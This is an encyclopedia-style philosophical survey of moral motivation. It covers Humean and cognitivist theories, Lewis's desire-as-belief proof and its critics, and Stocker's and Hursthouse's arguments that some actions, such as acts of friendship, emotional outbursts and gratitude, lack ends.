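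Stocker also argued that people can be attracted to the bad. Someone who hates a colleague may want to do something because it would harm him, without thinking that the harm would be good. This case is a problem for anyone who thinks that every desire involves a favourable judgement, as the doctrine that Davidson traced to Aquinas implies. Only the case of the politician, who has the evaluative belief without the desire, threatens the claim that evaluative beliefs motivate.

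McDowell answers cases like the politician's by saying that the unmoved person does not fully share the virtuous person's view of the situation. His appreciation of other people's suffering has become clouded, though he would still say the same things about it. This is sometimes plausible. The brother on the sofa may agree that their uncle is dying and never picture him in the hospital bed. But if the only evidence that someone's view is clouded is that he fails to act, McDowell is open to a version of Platts's complaint against Humeans, who attribute a desire to everyone who acts. McDowell would be denying a clear view to everyone who fails to act. He needs some independent sign that the brother's view is clouded, such as his noticing or remembering less.

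Dancy allowed that the traveller's belief might be exactly the same whether or not it moves her. He distinguished a state that can motivate in its own right from one that must motivate whenever it occurs, and a belief might be only the first kind. Her belief might move her today without help from any desire, yet fail to move her next month when she is depressed. Her not being depressed would then be a condition for the belief to move her, but not part of what moves her. Similarly, a match will not light if it is damp, but we do not say that its dryness lit it. Dancy held a parallel view about normative reasons, that a consideration can favour an action in one case but not in another.

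A Humean may reply that the healthy traveller has a desire to go, which the depressed one lacks. Dancy could agree, since he thinks that the desire is her being moved. Both sides therefore expect the desire to vanish when depression sets in. They disagree about whether its absence explains why she stays at home or is just part of what we describe when we call her unmoved, and Stocker's cases cannot settle this.

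Desires can also fail to move us, which is a further reason to doubt that separability favours the Humean. A tired man may badly want a glass of water, know that there is water in the kitchen, and stay in his chair. Nobody concludes that his desires can't move him. The Humean will say that a desire is a disposition, and that tiredness can stop a disposition from having its usual effect. But a cognitivist can say the same of an evaluative belief.

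Stocker's cases do succeed against one view left open in the previous section, that the traveller's desire to visit her uncle simply is her belief that she ought to. If she can keep the belief and lose the desire, they are not the same state. Anyone who identifies them has to say either that she keeps both and neither moves her, or that she has lost some of the belief. Skelton concludes that Dancy neither adequately defends the pure theory nor refutes the Humean view of motivation.

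### Lewis's proof

David Lewis thought he could show mathematically that one kind of tie between desire and evaluative belief is impossible. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. A member of the department reluctantly votes for Meane because he believes that hiring him would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have defeated a desire, but Lewis replies that the voter also desires to hire the best candidate. He calls this desire cold, to distinguish it from warm desires, which we take pleasure in the thought of satisfying.

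If "desire" covers everything that moves us, an opponent of the Humean theory has to say that some beliefs are desires or necessarily accompany them. Lewis stated one version of this idea in terms of Bayesian decision theory, which represents an agent's confidence in a proposition by a number between 0 and 1, and how much she wants it to be true by another number. When she learns something, she rules out the possibilities that conflict with it and raises her confidence in the rest proportionally.

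Lewis's target was the thesis that a rational agent wants a proposition to be true exactly as much as she believes that its truth would be good. For any proposition A,

V(A) = C(A is good),

where V measures how much she values A and C how confident she is. Lewis left out degrees of goodness, so A is either good or not. If the traveller is 50 per cent confident that visiting her uncle would be good, she values the visit at ½.

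Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true does not change how much a rational agent values A. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, call this assumption Invariance. Together with the thesis, it has an awkward consequence. If learning A leaves V(A) as it was, and V(A) always equals the probability that A is good, then learning A must leave that probability as it was too:

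C(A is good, given A) = C(A is good).

So the traveller's confidence that the visit would be good must not depend on whether she makes it. Her beliefs may satisfy this condition at first, but learning something ordinary can change that. Suppose she gives a probability of ¼ to each of the four combinations of visiting or not visiting and the visit's being good or not good. A cousin who knows her character and her uncle's wishes then tells her that she will visit, or the visit would be good, or both. This rules out the combination in which she doesn't visit and the visit wouldn't be good, and the probability of each of the other three rises to ⅓.

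| | The visit would be good | The visit would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She visits | ¼, then ⅓ | ¼, then ⅓ |
| She does not visit | ¼, then ⅓ | ¼, then 0 |

Before the cousin spoke, the probability that the visit would be good was ½, whether or not we assume that she visits. Afterwards it is ⅔, but it is still ½ if we consider only the cases in which she visits, because those two cases remain equally likely. By Lewis's thesis, she should now value the visit at ⅔. If she then learns that she will visit, she can't satisfy both the thesis, which requires her to value it at ½, and Invariance, which requires her to keep valuing it at ⅔.

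Loosening the thesis, so that desire only nearly equals belief or is proportional to it, does not solve the problem. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between the two probabilities can be large and can go in either direction. The argument about learning "A, or A is good" comes from Lewis's 1996 sequel; his first proof, in 1988, was more complicated.

### Replies to the proof

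Huw Price (1989) proposed changing the formula slightly, so that how much the traveller wants to visit equals her confidence that the visit would be good *given that she makes it*. In the example, that figure is ½ before the cousin speaks and stays at ½ both afterwards and when she learns that she will go, so the contradiction disappears. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis answered that Price's formula amounts to a much stronger doctrine, on which there is a single objective good and how much any rational agent wants something equals her confidence that this good would come about if the thing happened. The traveller and her brother would then have to want the visit equally if they were rational and had the same evidence and initial beliefs.

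Lewis called this doctrine "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. Price's formula therefore preserves a connection between desire and evaluative belief, and Lewis objected only that the connection is too strong. Campbell thinks Price can avoid even this objection, because each agent could measure outcomes against a different good.

Campbell also argues that the proof fails against the original thesis. He derives from it the claim that the probability that A is good must equal the probability that something good happens given A. If so, the four combinations in the table misrepresent the traveller's beliefs, because "the visit would be good" is not a separate proposition that can be true or false in each row. He concludes that Lewis assumed something inconsistent with the thesis he was attacking. But if a rational person could have the beliefs in the table, that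 counts against the thesis, which implies that she can't. As Campbell acknowledges, Lewis had also argued earlier that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way, although those results are disputed.

Hájek and Pettit look instead at what "good" refers to. Lewis's proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition while the agent's probabilities change. But which proposition it expresses might depend on her state of mind. If "the visit would be good" means that she approves of the visit, or "the visit would be right" means that it offers the best prospects as she now judges them, then the words express a new proposition when her beliefs change. The ⅔ in the example is the probability of the old proposition, so her desire does not have to match it.

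This reply makes the tie between belief and desire possible for a rational agent, but it raises a problem for those who think that goodness is the same for everyone. If the traveller says that the visit would be good and her brother says that it wouldn't, each is reporting an attitude, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. They think the problem is smaller for "right" than for "good", since the traveller and her brother could agree about what is good and differ only in what they know. Lewis had foreseen a reply of this kind and thought it too easy. If we may pick a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one whose probability matches the desire, but nothing entitles us to call it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and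 Pettit meet this objection to the extent that they have independent grounds for reading "good" or "right" in their way.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offer opponents of the Humean theory three other replies to the proof. They may adopt a version of causal decision theory, which assesses acts by what they would bring about. They may say that the proof applies only to agents far more idealised than people. Or they may deny that decision theory can express their view. This last reply seems the most natural for McDowell. He was describing how a virtuous person sees a situation, and for him a number representing confidence that an act is good would leave out most of what matters.

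Invariance is the premise that has fared worst. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) shows that Lewis's thesis and Invariance can both hold if facts about what is good are probabilistically independent of all other facts, and the agent learns only about the other facts. The cousin's message does not meet the second condition, since it concerns both. Bradley and List argue that Invariance is no longer plausible if the two sorts of fact are correlated. For example, if the traveller trusts her own judgement about family duties, learning that she will visit gives her some evidence that the visit is right, and she may reasonably value it more than she did. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that Invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used.

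Lewis's argument fails without Invariance, but Bradley and Stefánsson have a different argument that refutes every version of the simple thesis with only two levels of goodness. They have more hope for a proposal in Broome (1991), *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected* goodness. This is the sum of the degrees of goodness the thing might have, each multiplied by its probability. If the traveller thinks the visit is equally likely to do great good or a little good, she should want it to a middling degree, although she is certain that it would do some good. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this proposal.

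*A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) shows that even this proposal is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson find it consistent with decision theory as long as the contents of propositions about value are not fixed, which is close to what Hájek and Pettit proposed.

We learn little from Lewis's proof or the replies to it about what makes the traveller start running. As Bradley and Stefánsson argue, the thesis Lewis attacked is about what rationality requires, so a Humean like Smith could accept it. Stocker's politician would not be a counterexample to the thesis, because he may not be fully rational. A belief could also cause a desire without matching it in strength, so even a perfect proof would not affect Nagel's view.

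### Desires as beliefs about reasons

The philosopher Alex Gregory holds that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. The traveller's belief that her duty gives her a reason to visit her uncle is therefore a desire to visit him. Gregory can agree with Smith that every action involves a desire and with Platts that an evaluative belief can move us, but he rejects Smith's view that such beliefs are distinct from desires.

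The view is easier to defend than it may seem, because a person can have a reason to do something she ought not to do. A smoker who has sworn to quit may want a cigarette and think it would be foolish to have one. His desire fits Gregory's view if he believes that the pleasure gives him some reason to smoke. Someone who wants to hurt a colleague is harder to accommodate. He may think that the colleague deserves it or that it would be satisfying, and both are thoughts about reasons. But Stocker's point was that harm can attract people who do not think there is any reason to cause it, and Gregory has to deny either that this happens or that the attraction is a desire.

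Smith's example of sharks raises another problem. If sharks have desires, and having a desire means having a belief about reasons, then sharks have beliefs about reasons. A defender could say that such beliefs require very little, or that sharks have drives that merely resemble our desires. The first answer makes it less clear what a belief about reasons is.

The depressed person is the hardest case for the view. On this view, if she believes as firmly as ever that she has a reason to see her friends, she must also want to see them. But many depressed people would say that they don't want to do anything. One could reply that she still has the desire but depression keeps it from moving her. This reply is not ad hoc, since Humeans say something similar about the tired man who wants water, but it requires discounting what depressed people say about themselves.

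Some philosophers find this too strong and hold that a desire is an appearance that one has a reason, with or without the belief that one does. Revenge might seem called for to someone who believes it isn't, just as the driver in the previous section sees puddles on a dry road without believing they are there. This view handles irrational desires better than Gregory's does, but it gives up the claim that desires are beliefs, so it doesn't support the view that evaluative *beliefs* move us.

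### Acting because one believes it right

May argues for the more modest claim that evaluative beliefs can produce desires. He calls a desire "ultimate" if it does not serve any other desire, and takes the Humean view to be that all ultimate desires are unmotivated. He accepts that nobody acts intentionally without a desire to do so. His opponents are therefore Humeans like Sinhababu, and he counts Smith as an ally.

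May's main case, adapted from Stephen Darwall, is about Roberta, who grew up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the southern United States. She comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and because of this belief she spends a few hours a week promoting a boycott. May thinks that the belief can explain and make sense of her desire to help without any earlier desire. Sinhababu thinks that she already had a desire that others not suffer, and treats her shock and dismay at the film as evidence of that desire.

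May replies that his version of the case says only that Roberta has the moral belief and that it is part of what causes her to help. Sinhababu needs a reason to think that there must always be an older desire, whatever the details of a case like this. But May can't just assume that there are cases without one, either. Roberta's distress does suggest that she cared about suffering before she formed any view about her obligations. A better example for May would be someone whose moral belief came before their feelings.

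May borrows an example from Smith. A friend reads the philosopher Peter Singer and becomes a utilitarian, believing that strangers' interests count as much as his family's. He starts giving strangers as much help as his relatives. Later he changes his mind and goes back to putting his family first. His motivation follows his beliefs each time. A Humean can explain this by saying that he wanted all along to do whatever was right, and only his beliefs about what was right changed. On this account, he wants to help strangers only as a means of doing what is right. May finds it more natural to say that he came to want to help strangers because he thought it right.

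The Humean explanation seems better than May allows. If the traveller believes at first that the train is quicker and later that the plane is, her plans will change while her desire to arrive stays the same, and nobody finds that explanation strained. The friend's case might count against it, because he seems to care about the strangers themselves. But he could have begun helping them in order to do the right thing and come to care about them later, and the example does not show which came first.

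May also appeals to how people ordinarily explain their actions. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed a posthumous pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, he said that he just thought it was the right thing to do. Because such explanations are common and mention no desire, May argues that Humeans must justify adding one. He grants that the question is partly empirical and leaves the experimental evidence to a companion paper. Crist's remark is weak evidence, however, because, as Davidson observed, people leave out whatever goes without saying. A politician who says that a pardon is right doesn't need to add that he wants to do what is right.

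A case that May adapts from Warren Quinn is more of a problem for the Humean. A man turns on every radio that he believes is off. He does not want to hear anything, or dislike silence, or see anything good about radios being on. His disposition to turn them on is a desire by Smith's 1994 definition, and he has a suitable belief, but the two together don't show what appeals to him about doing it. If an explanation by reasons has to show what the agent saw in the action, as Davidson thought, then a bare disposition is not enough, and an evaluative belief could supply what is missing. A Humean can answer that someone with an ordinary desire also tends to take pleasure in the thought of satisfying it, and that the radio man does not.

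Smith's own explanation of how evaluative beliefs lead to action appeals to what rationality requires. Neta (2018), in *The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious*, objects that if a person believes she ought to act but doesn't want to, she can remove the irrationality either by acquiring the desire or by dropping the belief. The requirement alone does not explain why she does one rather than the other, and dropping the belief may be more rational if she had poor grounds for it. Smith could answer that people tend to bring their desires into line with their beliefs, not just that they are required to. But he would then be relying on a psychological claim that is only usually true, since Stocker's politician is an exception.

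Neta describes getting $50 too much in change from a shopkeeper he despises. He could use the money and has no ambition to be an especially good person, but he walks back and returns it. He concedes to Smith that beliefs do not motivate. He says he was moved by its being *obvious* to him that he had to return the money, which he thinks is neither a belief nor a desire. He might go on finding it obvious even after meeting a seemingly compelling argument that all private property is theft, whereas a belief ought to give way to the evidence. He allows that a belief and a desire may be present whenever this happens, but denies that they are the source of his motivation.

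This is a version of McDowell's view, and it fits the shopkeeper case well. It fits the traveller less well if she spent a week deliberating about whether she owed her uncle a visit and decided, without much confidence, that she did, because nothing about her duty is obvious to her. If she runs for the plane because of that conclusion, either her hesitant belief moved her or a desire did.

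## Purpose: Stocker's case that not all action is for an end

Pure cognitivists deny that a desire has to set the traveller running, but they can agree with the Humean that she has a goal, which is to reach her uncle. Michael Stocker questioned this shared assumption in *Values and purposes* (1981), where he argued that to act out of friendship is not to pursue a goal.

Stocker's argument depends on distinguishing ends, purposes, motives and values, which are easy to confuse. An end is something a person tries to achieve or serve by acting. A purpose is the end she has on a particular occasion. Many people have health as an end, but it is someone's purpose in taking the stairs only if she takes them for her health. A motive is whatever moves her to act. It may be a purpose, but it may also be pity, anger or gratitude, none of which is a result she is trying to achieve. A value is something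 she considers important, such as honesty, whether or not she is trying to produce more of it.

### Acting for the sake of friendship and acting out of it

In English, "for the sake of" usually introduces an end and "out of" introduces a motive. Stocker marked the difference with two Greek words, *telos* for the end of an act and *arche* for its source. Suppose that Ruth, an old friend of the traveller's, is recovering from an operation in the same hospital as the uncle. The traveller visits her uncle because she thinks she ought to. She visits Ruth out of friendship. Stocker's argument about such visits runs roughly as follows:

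1. Someone who acts for the sake of a friendship aims to gain, keep or strengthen it.
2. She can have that aim without acting out of any liking or concern for the other person.
3. Nobody acts out of friendship without acting out of liking or concern.
4. So aiming at the friendship is not, in itself, acting out of friendship.
5. The same holds for any other end one might put in the friendship's place.
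6. So acting out of friendship does not consist in seeking an end.

Hildebrand (2025), in *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship*, quotes the cases Stocker used to support the second step. One person courts another so that they will become friends. Another does a favour because he values a friendship and believes that it will suffer if he doesn't. A third has no wish to do what his friend asks and feels nothing for him at that moment, but does it because friendship requires it. All three act for the sake of a friendship, but none of them needs to act out of, "or even with", concern for the friend.

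The argument depends most on its fifth step, because the cases concern only one end. Acting for the friend's own good, the obvious substitute for that end, isn't enough to make an act one of friendship. A hospital volunteer who has never met Ruth may want her to feel better for her own sake. He is being kind, but he isn't acting out of friendship.

Stocker contrasted acting for the sake of the friendship with acting for the sake of the *friend*, and as Hildebrand notes, the latter seems to reintroduce an end. But the phrase is ambiguous. The philosopher J. David Velleman, writing about Kant, explains that a person is an end in the sense that we care about some things for her sake, out of concern for her. Ruth is an end in that sense, but she already exists, so nobody can bring her about. In a passage quoted in Stern and Watts's *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Velleman says that love is an attitude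 towards the beloved "but not toward any result at all". Stocker claimed that there are no ends "properly so-called" whose pursuit amounts to acting out of friendship, and that qualification leaves room for ends in Velleman's sense.

Even so, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Even if acting out of friendship does not *consist* in seeking an end, a person may still seek one whenever she acts out of friendship. The traveller takes the lift to reach the fourth floor and brings a magazine to amuse Ruth. Hildebrand takes Stocker to make the stronger claim that a friend acts for no end at all. Only that claim conflicts with the Humean theory. Smith holds that every action involves a desire for some outcome, but not that this desire explains why the act is friendly.

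We can test the stronger claim by describing the hospital visit in both ways and asking what the traveller would do if things went differently.

| What happens | If her purpose is to cheer Ruth up | If she goes out of friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's sister has already cheered her up | She no longer has a reason to go | She goes anyway |
| The ward's entertainer would do it better | She should send the entertainer | She may send the entertainer, and she goes as well |
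| Ruth is asleep when she arrives | The visit has so far failed | She may be glad to sit with her for a while |

If the traveller's purpose were to cheer Ruth up, the visit would be one means among several, and she ought to be ready to replace it with a better one. Keeping the friendship alive fits no better as her purpose, since a well-chosen present might do that too. Either purpose would make the visit replaceable, which it isn't. Ruling out these two purposes does not show that she has none.

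Hildebrand thinks that Stocker idealises friends. People who move to a new city go to social events with the goal of making friends, and the goal recedes as they grow fond of someone but never quite disappears. A man who notices that he is losing touch with an old friend may write to save the friendship, even though he now feels more warmly towards newer friends. Someone may visit a sick friend without feeling moved to, expecting the concern to return. Hildebrand counts all of these as acts of friendship, and it would be harsh not to. But they show only that friends sometimes act for the sake of the friendship, and the Humean needs every friendly act to have an end. Hildebrand does not claim that every friendly act has one, and agrees that friendship is not mainly a matter of goals.

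### What a Humean can count as an end

The quickest Humean reply is that the act itself can be the end. The traveller wants to visit Ruth and believes she can do so by walking into the ward. Aristotle already distinguished ends that are products, such as a house, from ends that are activities. On this reply, the table above shows only that the traveller's end is an activity. An entertainer can cheer Ruth up, but he can't make the traveller's visit.

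The word "purpose" still has some content on this reading. If visiting Ruth is the traveller's end, she will take the stairs when the lift is out of order, ask for directions when she is lost, and be frustrated if the ward is closed. None of this is true of someone who sneezes. Smith's premise that a motivating reason involves having a goal therefore still holds, but only in a sense that leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask what someone is doing something *for*. "She is visiting Ruth in order to visit Ruth" is true but does not show what she sees in the visit, as Davidson thought an explanation by reasons must.

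A Humean can add to the description of the end and say that the traveller wants to do something *for Ruth*, or to visit her *as a friend*. This makes the end more informative by including the motive in it. But someone who feels nothing for Ruth might want very much to be the sort of person who visits her friends out of friendship. Her goal is to visit Ruth out of friendship, and she can't achieve it just by turning up with that goal in mind. Whether she visits out of friendship depends on how she feels about Ruth, and adding friendship to the content of her goal doesn't change that.

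The Humean would do better to treat the motive as the source of the desire, not as part of the end. The traveller wants Ruth to be well and wants to be with her, and she has these desires because they are friends. Something like this must be right if friendship requires a shared history, as Hurka (2006) suggests in *Value and Friendship*. Two strangers might read about each other in the newspaper and each come to care more for the other's good than for anyone else's. They would have the desires of friends, but we would hesitate to call them friends because they have never met. A shared past can explain why someone has an end, but it can't be the end, since nobody can now bring it about. The Humean account therefore keeps Stocker's distinction between source and end.

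The remaining reply puts the goal in the background. The moral philosopher Peter Railton proposed this on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by the good they do. A consequentialist can visit Ruth out of affection rather than to increase the total good, while being disposed to change her ways if her friendships stopped doing good. Cocking and Oakley (1995) answer in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that the conditions under which a person would end a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. On their view, someone who would drop Ruth as soon as she could do more good elsewhere is less than a friend to her, even if the thought never crosses her mind. Railton's defenders have replied that a consequentialist who sees this has good reason to lose the disposition to drop Ruth.

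A background condition is not a purpose, whoever is right about friendship. The traveller would turn back if the hospital were on fire, but she is not visiting Ruth in order to avoid being burnt. If every consideration that would have stopped her counted as one of her ends, she would have thousands of ends on every visit, and listing them would not explain why she came. A goal at the back of someone's mind is different if it still guides what she does, as when the newcomer to the city picks the evening class with the most people of her own age. The newcomer has a purpose in the ordinary sense, so her case is a good example for the Humean, but she is not acting out of friendship alone.

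### Whether values are only for promoting

The hospital table also bears on a dispute about normative reasons. According to the view T. M. Scanlon called teleological, only states of affairs have value, and the only appropriate response to that value is to bring them about or preserve them. Scanlon objected in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who values friendship sees reasons, above all, to be a good friend by being loyal, staying in touch and caring about her friends' interests. We would not think a man showed how much he valued friendship if he "betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones".

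Hurka defends a subtler version of the teleological view against this example. He assumes, first, that friendship is a higher-level good because it consists of fitting attitudes to other goods, such as the friend's happiness, knowledge and success. Second, he assumes that these other goods have more value from the friend's point of view than similar goods in a stranger's life, because of the two friends' shared history. Third, he assumes that an attitude always has less value than its object.

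To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that from the traveller's point of view a certain amount of happiness is worth 12 if it is Ruth's and 4 if it is a stranger's. Hurka suggests, as an illustration, that an attitude might have a quarter of the value of its object. One stranger's friendly concern for another's happiness is then worth 1 to the traveller, and she would have to produce more than twelve such attitudes among strangers to outweigh the loss of Ruth's happiness. Hurka can therefore agree with Scanlon that it is usually wrong to sacrifice a friend to create more friendships, though he thinks this priority is not absolute. He can also accept rules against lying that hold whatever the consequences, and say that it is worse to break them with a friend than with a stranger.

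Hurka's defence succeeds against the betrayal example as Scanlon stated it, partly by adopting something that Stocker and Scanlon both wanted. On this account, a good friend mainly promotes her friend's happiness, and the friendship itself matters much less. Hurka mentions the worry that this gets the order wrong, because for Scanlon the reasons to care about a friend follow from the value of friendship, while for Hurka they come before it.

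This exchange doesn't settle what moved the traveller, since Hurka and Scanlon disagree about what there is reason to do, and Hurka points out that friends may want each other's happiness without any thought of its being good. Crystal Thorpe's "The Limits of Teleology", which Chan (2008) introduces in *Moral Psychology Today*, links values more closely to motivation. Thorpe argues that a person who applies a moral rule to a case, or just sees which features of it matter most, can reach a decision without working out the means to any end. Her action is then driven by a value rather than a goal. Suppose Ruth asks the traveller whether she looks ill, and the traveller sees that honesty matters more here than comfort and says yes. The traveller did not tell the truth in order to increase the amount of honesty in the world. A Humean will reply that telling the truth was still her goal, in the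 thin sense of "goal" in which the act is its own end. Thorpe seems to be right about the reasoning, but a Humean can accept that and still say that the traveller had a goal in this thin sense.

### Tearing up a photograph

A Humean can usually find long-standing desires behind a friendship, but they are harder to find behind outbursts of emotion. In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse described Jane, who gouges holes in a photograph of Joan in a fit of hatred. Other people kick doors in anger, jump up and down for joy, ruffle the hair of someone they love, or cover their faces in shame in the dark, where nobody can see them, and a widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes.

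Hursthouse called an action arational, as opposed to irrational, if the agent does it intentionally, does not do it for a reason, and would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* quotes her explanation of the second condition, which is that no true description of the form "X did it (in order) to…" will reveal the favourable light in which the agent saw what she did. Hursthouse did not deny that Jane wants to gouge holes in the photograph, but Jane does not believe that doing so will get her anything. Bloom, in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, quotes Hursthouse's remark that the belief needed to complete the belief-desire pair would have to be "something absurd". The belief that Joan will feel the gouging would be absurd, for example, and Jane does not hold it.

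In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) report that Hursthouse considered two less absurd pairs of desire and belief. Jane might want to express her hatred and believe that this would do so, or she might want pleasure and believe that this would give her some. People sometimes do act on such desires and beliefs, but they often do such things with no separate wish to express anything and no expectation of enjoying it.

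Smith replied to Hursthouse in "The Possibility of Philosophy of Action" (1998) with a desire and a belief that she had not considered. The widower desires to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes that he can do so just by doing what he is doing. The belief is odd, because the means and the end are the same, but Smith's theory had always allowed for things that an agent can "just do". Smith found the resulting explanation "distinctly unsatisfying", since it doesn't explain why anyone would want to do such a thing. He therefore added the widower's grief to the explanation. Grief by its nature disposes people to think, want and do many things, such as holding close whatever reminds them of the person they have lost, which explains the widower's desire.

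Kovach and De Lancey objected that the desire is now redundant. If grief disposes people to *do* such things, the widower's grief is enough to explain what he does. Smith has a good answer to this. Grief also makes people weep and lie awake, which they don't do intentionally. His grief alone doesn't explain why rolling around in the clothes is an action and weeping is not. Anyone who drops the desire has to find another way to distinguish the two.

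Hursthouse's second condition, however, is unaffected. "He rolled in her clothes in order to roll in her clothes" has the right grammatical form but doesn't show what he saw in doing so. Smith and Hursthouse can both be right about the widower, because Smith describes him as having a goal in the thin sense, while Hursthouse denies that he had one in the fuller sense.

Peter Goldie tried to show that such actions have more of a purpose. We can immediately understand why someone who hates Joan would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but not why she would want to scratch out the eyes in a picture. Goldie suggested that Jane wishes to attack Joan, knows that she mustn't, and imagines doing it, using the photograph as a symbol. As Scarantino and Nielsen point out, Jane could imagine all this while sitting still, so the wish does not explain why she attacks the picture. Goldie conceded that nothing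 symbolic happens when an angry man kicks a table, and that Hursthouse's explanation is probably right in that case.

Sabine Döring went further and argued that emotions move people by how they feel, with no desire as a component. Her account connects with the idea of direction of fit. Grief for a mother represents her death as a loss, and no change anyone could make to the world would fit that representation. A desire specifies what would satisfy it, but nothing would satisfy grief. This is the best explanation so far of why mourning looks purposeless. It also explains some expressive acts that are not outbursts. A man who stands in silence at a grave may feel that the loss calls for something and that doing less would be inadequate. He isn't trying to produce a result, but he could explain why he is standing there.

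Scarantino and Nielsen agree that the emotion explains the act but think that Döring's appeal to feeling fails. They regard emotions as tendencies to act that take priority over a person's other concerns. On their view, some of Hursthouse's examples are ordinary means to what the emotion inclines a person to do. Others resemble the displacement behaviour of animals, which do something irrelevant when a strong tendency is blocked or conflicts with another. Jane's hatred inclines her to harm Joan, but something holds her back, and she tears the photograph instead. If that is right, we can't explain what Jane does without mentioning the end of harming Joan, even though she isn't tearing the photograph to achieve it.

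### Gratitude and revenge

Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that gratitude, revenge, remorse and pity also do not point to a result, and called them backward-looking motives. The agent's ground for doing good or harm to someone is something that has happened or is happening. Anscombe distinguished such grounds from mere mental causes. Martial music, for example, may excite a man into marching up and down, but he does not march in return for it. In gratitude and revenge, the agent has to think of the past event as good or bad, and of her own act as good or bad for the person concerned.

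Suppose the traveller gives a box of chocolates to the nurse who sat up with Ruth. If we ask her why, she will say that the nurse was kind to her friend. She mentions nothing in the future. We can say her end is to thank him, but thanking someone means responding to what he has done, so we can't describe her end without mentioning the past. The same is true of revenge. An avenger whose enemy falls downstairs by accident may feel cheated, although the enemy is suffering as much as the avenger could have wished. He wanted to hurt his enemy himself, and to do it because of what his enemy had done.

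These cases show that an end can depend on a ground, not that the traveller has no end. Because of that dependence, someone who knew only what results she was after would misunderstand what she was doing, and might think she was buying better treatment for Ruth. This gives Stocker some support, since the past kindness explains the gift in a way that no goal does. It also causes little trouble for a Humean, since the traveller wants to thank the nurse and believes she can do so by handing over the chocolates.

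### Acting on what seems good

The doctrine that whatever we desire seems good to us in some way is usually called the guise of the good. Davidson traced it to Aquinas, but it goes back to Aristotle. It differs from the claim that every action has a purpose, though the two are easily confused. A person might have a purpose that doesn't seem good to her in any way, such as hurting somebody out of spite. She might also do what seems good to her with no purpose beyond doing it, as when the traveller sits beside the sleeping Ruth.

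Stocker attacked both claims. In "Desiring the Bad", he began his attack on the guise of the good with people who want to harm someone without thinking the harm good. Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, quote lines he imagined them saying, such as "You stole her from me, now it's my turn to get even." Gary Watson gave similar examples, including a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face.

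Boyle and Lavin make the same reply that Humeans make about friendship. Stocker assumed that the avenger desires a result, someone's being hurt. If the desire is instead for the act of getting even, the avenger does see something good in it, because to think of an act as settling a score is to think well of it in at least one respect. Boyle and Lavin regard such desires, even the unreasonable ones, as primitive forms of a desire for justice.

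This is convincing about revenge but much less so about the squash player, who has nothing to avenge. Boyle and Lavin allow that some desires to harm may be purely sadistic, but they suggest that a sadist always has a further end, such as pleasure or power over other people. That may be true of most sadists, but the claim that it is true of all of them needs evidence, and Stocker's examples put that kind of claim in doubt. In a later essay, which Chan summarises, Stocker discussed Saint Augustine's story of stealing some pears and delighting in the theft because it was wrong. The philosopher Joseph Raz had argued that an act makes sense to us only if there was some good in it to attract the agent. Stocker replied that "because it was wrong" can be a perfectly intelligible answer when we ask what Augustine wanted in the pears.

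Boyle and Lavin do not think that examples can decide the matter, because the two sides disagree about how to describe them. On the older view, a reason for wanting something is a consideration that bears on what is good about it. Kieran Setiya, a critic of this view, holds that when someone acts on a reason she takes it as *her* reason, which is not the same as taking it to be a good one. Setiya can therefore accept the squash player's desire at face value, whereas Boyle and Lavin have to find something in it that looks good to him, if only for a moment and to a part of him that he would disown.

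### Acts without ends and states of mind

Boyle and Lavin also explain why purposes and mental states have seemed to belong together. Most philosophers today will say that someone ran in order to catch a plane, but they mean that her wanting to catch it caused her to run. On that view, an end explains an action only through a state of mind that precedes it, so it is natural to suppose that a philosopher who gives up the end gives up the state of mind as well.

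The widower shows why that would be a mistake. Even if he is not trying to achieve anything, he would not be rolling in those clothes unless he was grieving, and grief is a state of mind. If Scarantino and Nielsen are right, his emotion explains his behaviour without a desire and a means-end belief. The Humean theory would then be false of him, but his action would still have a psychological explanation. Similarly, the traveller in Stocker's example visits Ruth out of liking and concern, which are the traveller's attitudes whether or not they give her a goal. Someone who knew that Ruth was in hospital but cared nothing for her would have stayed away.

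An explanation can also cite an end without mentioning a state of mind. "To catch her flight" gives the traveller's purpose in running, and a philosopher who thinks that reasons are not mental states can accept it as it stands. Her gift to the nurse is more awkward for those who think that reasons are mental states, because she explained it by the nurse's kindness, which is neither a goal of hers nor a state of her mind. A defender of psychologism will say that she was moved by her belief that he had been kind, or by her gratitude, but she mentioned neither when he asked her what the chocolates were for.

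## Considerations as motivating reasons: Dancy's normative story

When the nurse asked the traveller what the chocolates were for, she said that he had been kind to Ruth. If another passenger asks why she is running, she will say that her flight leaves in fifteen minutes. Dancy holds in *Practical Reality* that such answers are usually right as they stand. On his view, her reasons are the nurse's kindness and the flight's imminent departure, not states of her mind. Smith calls this view the normative story.

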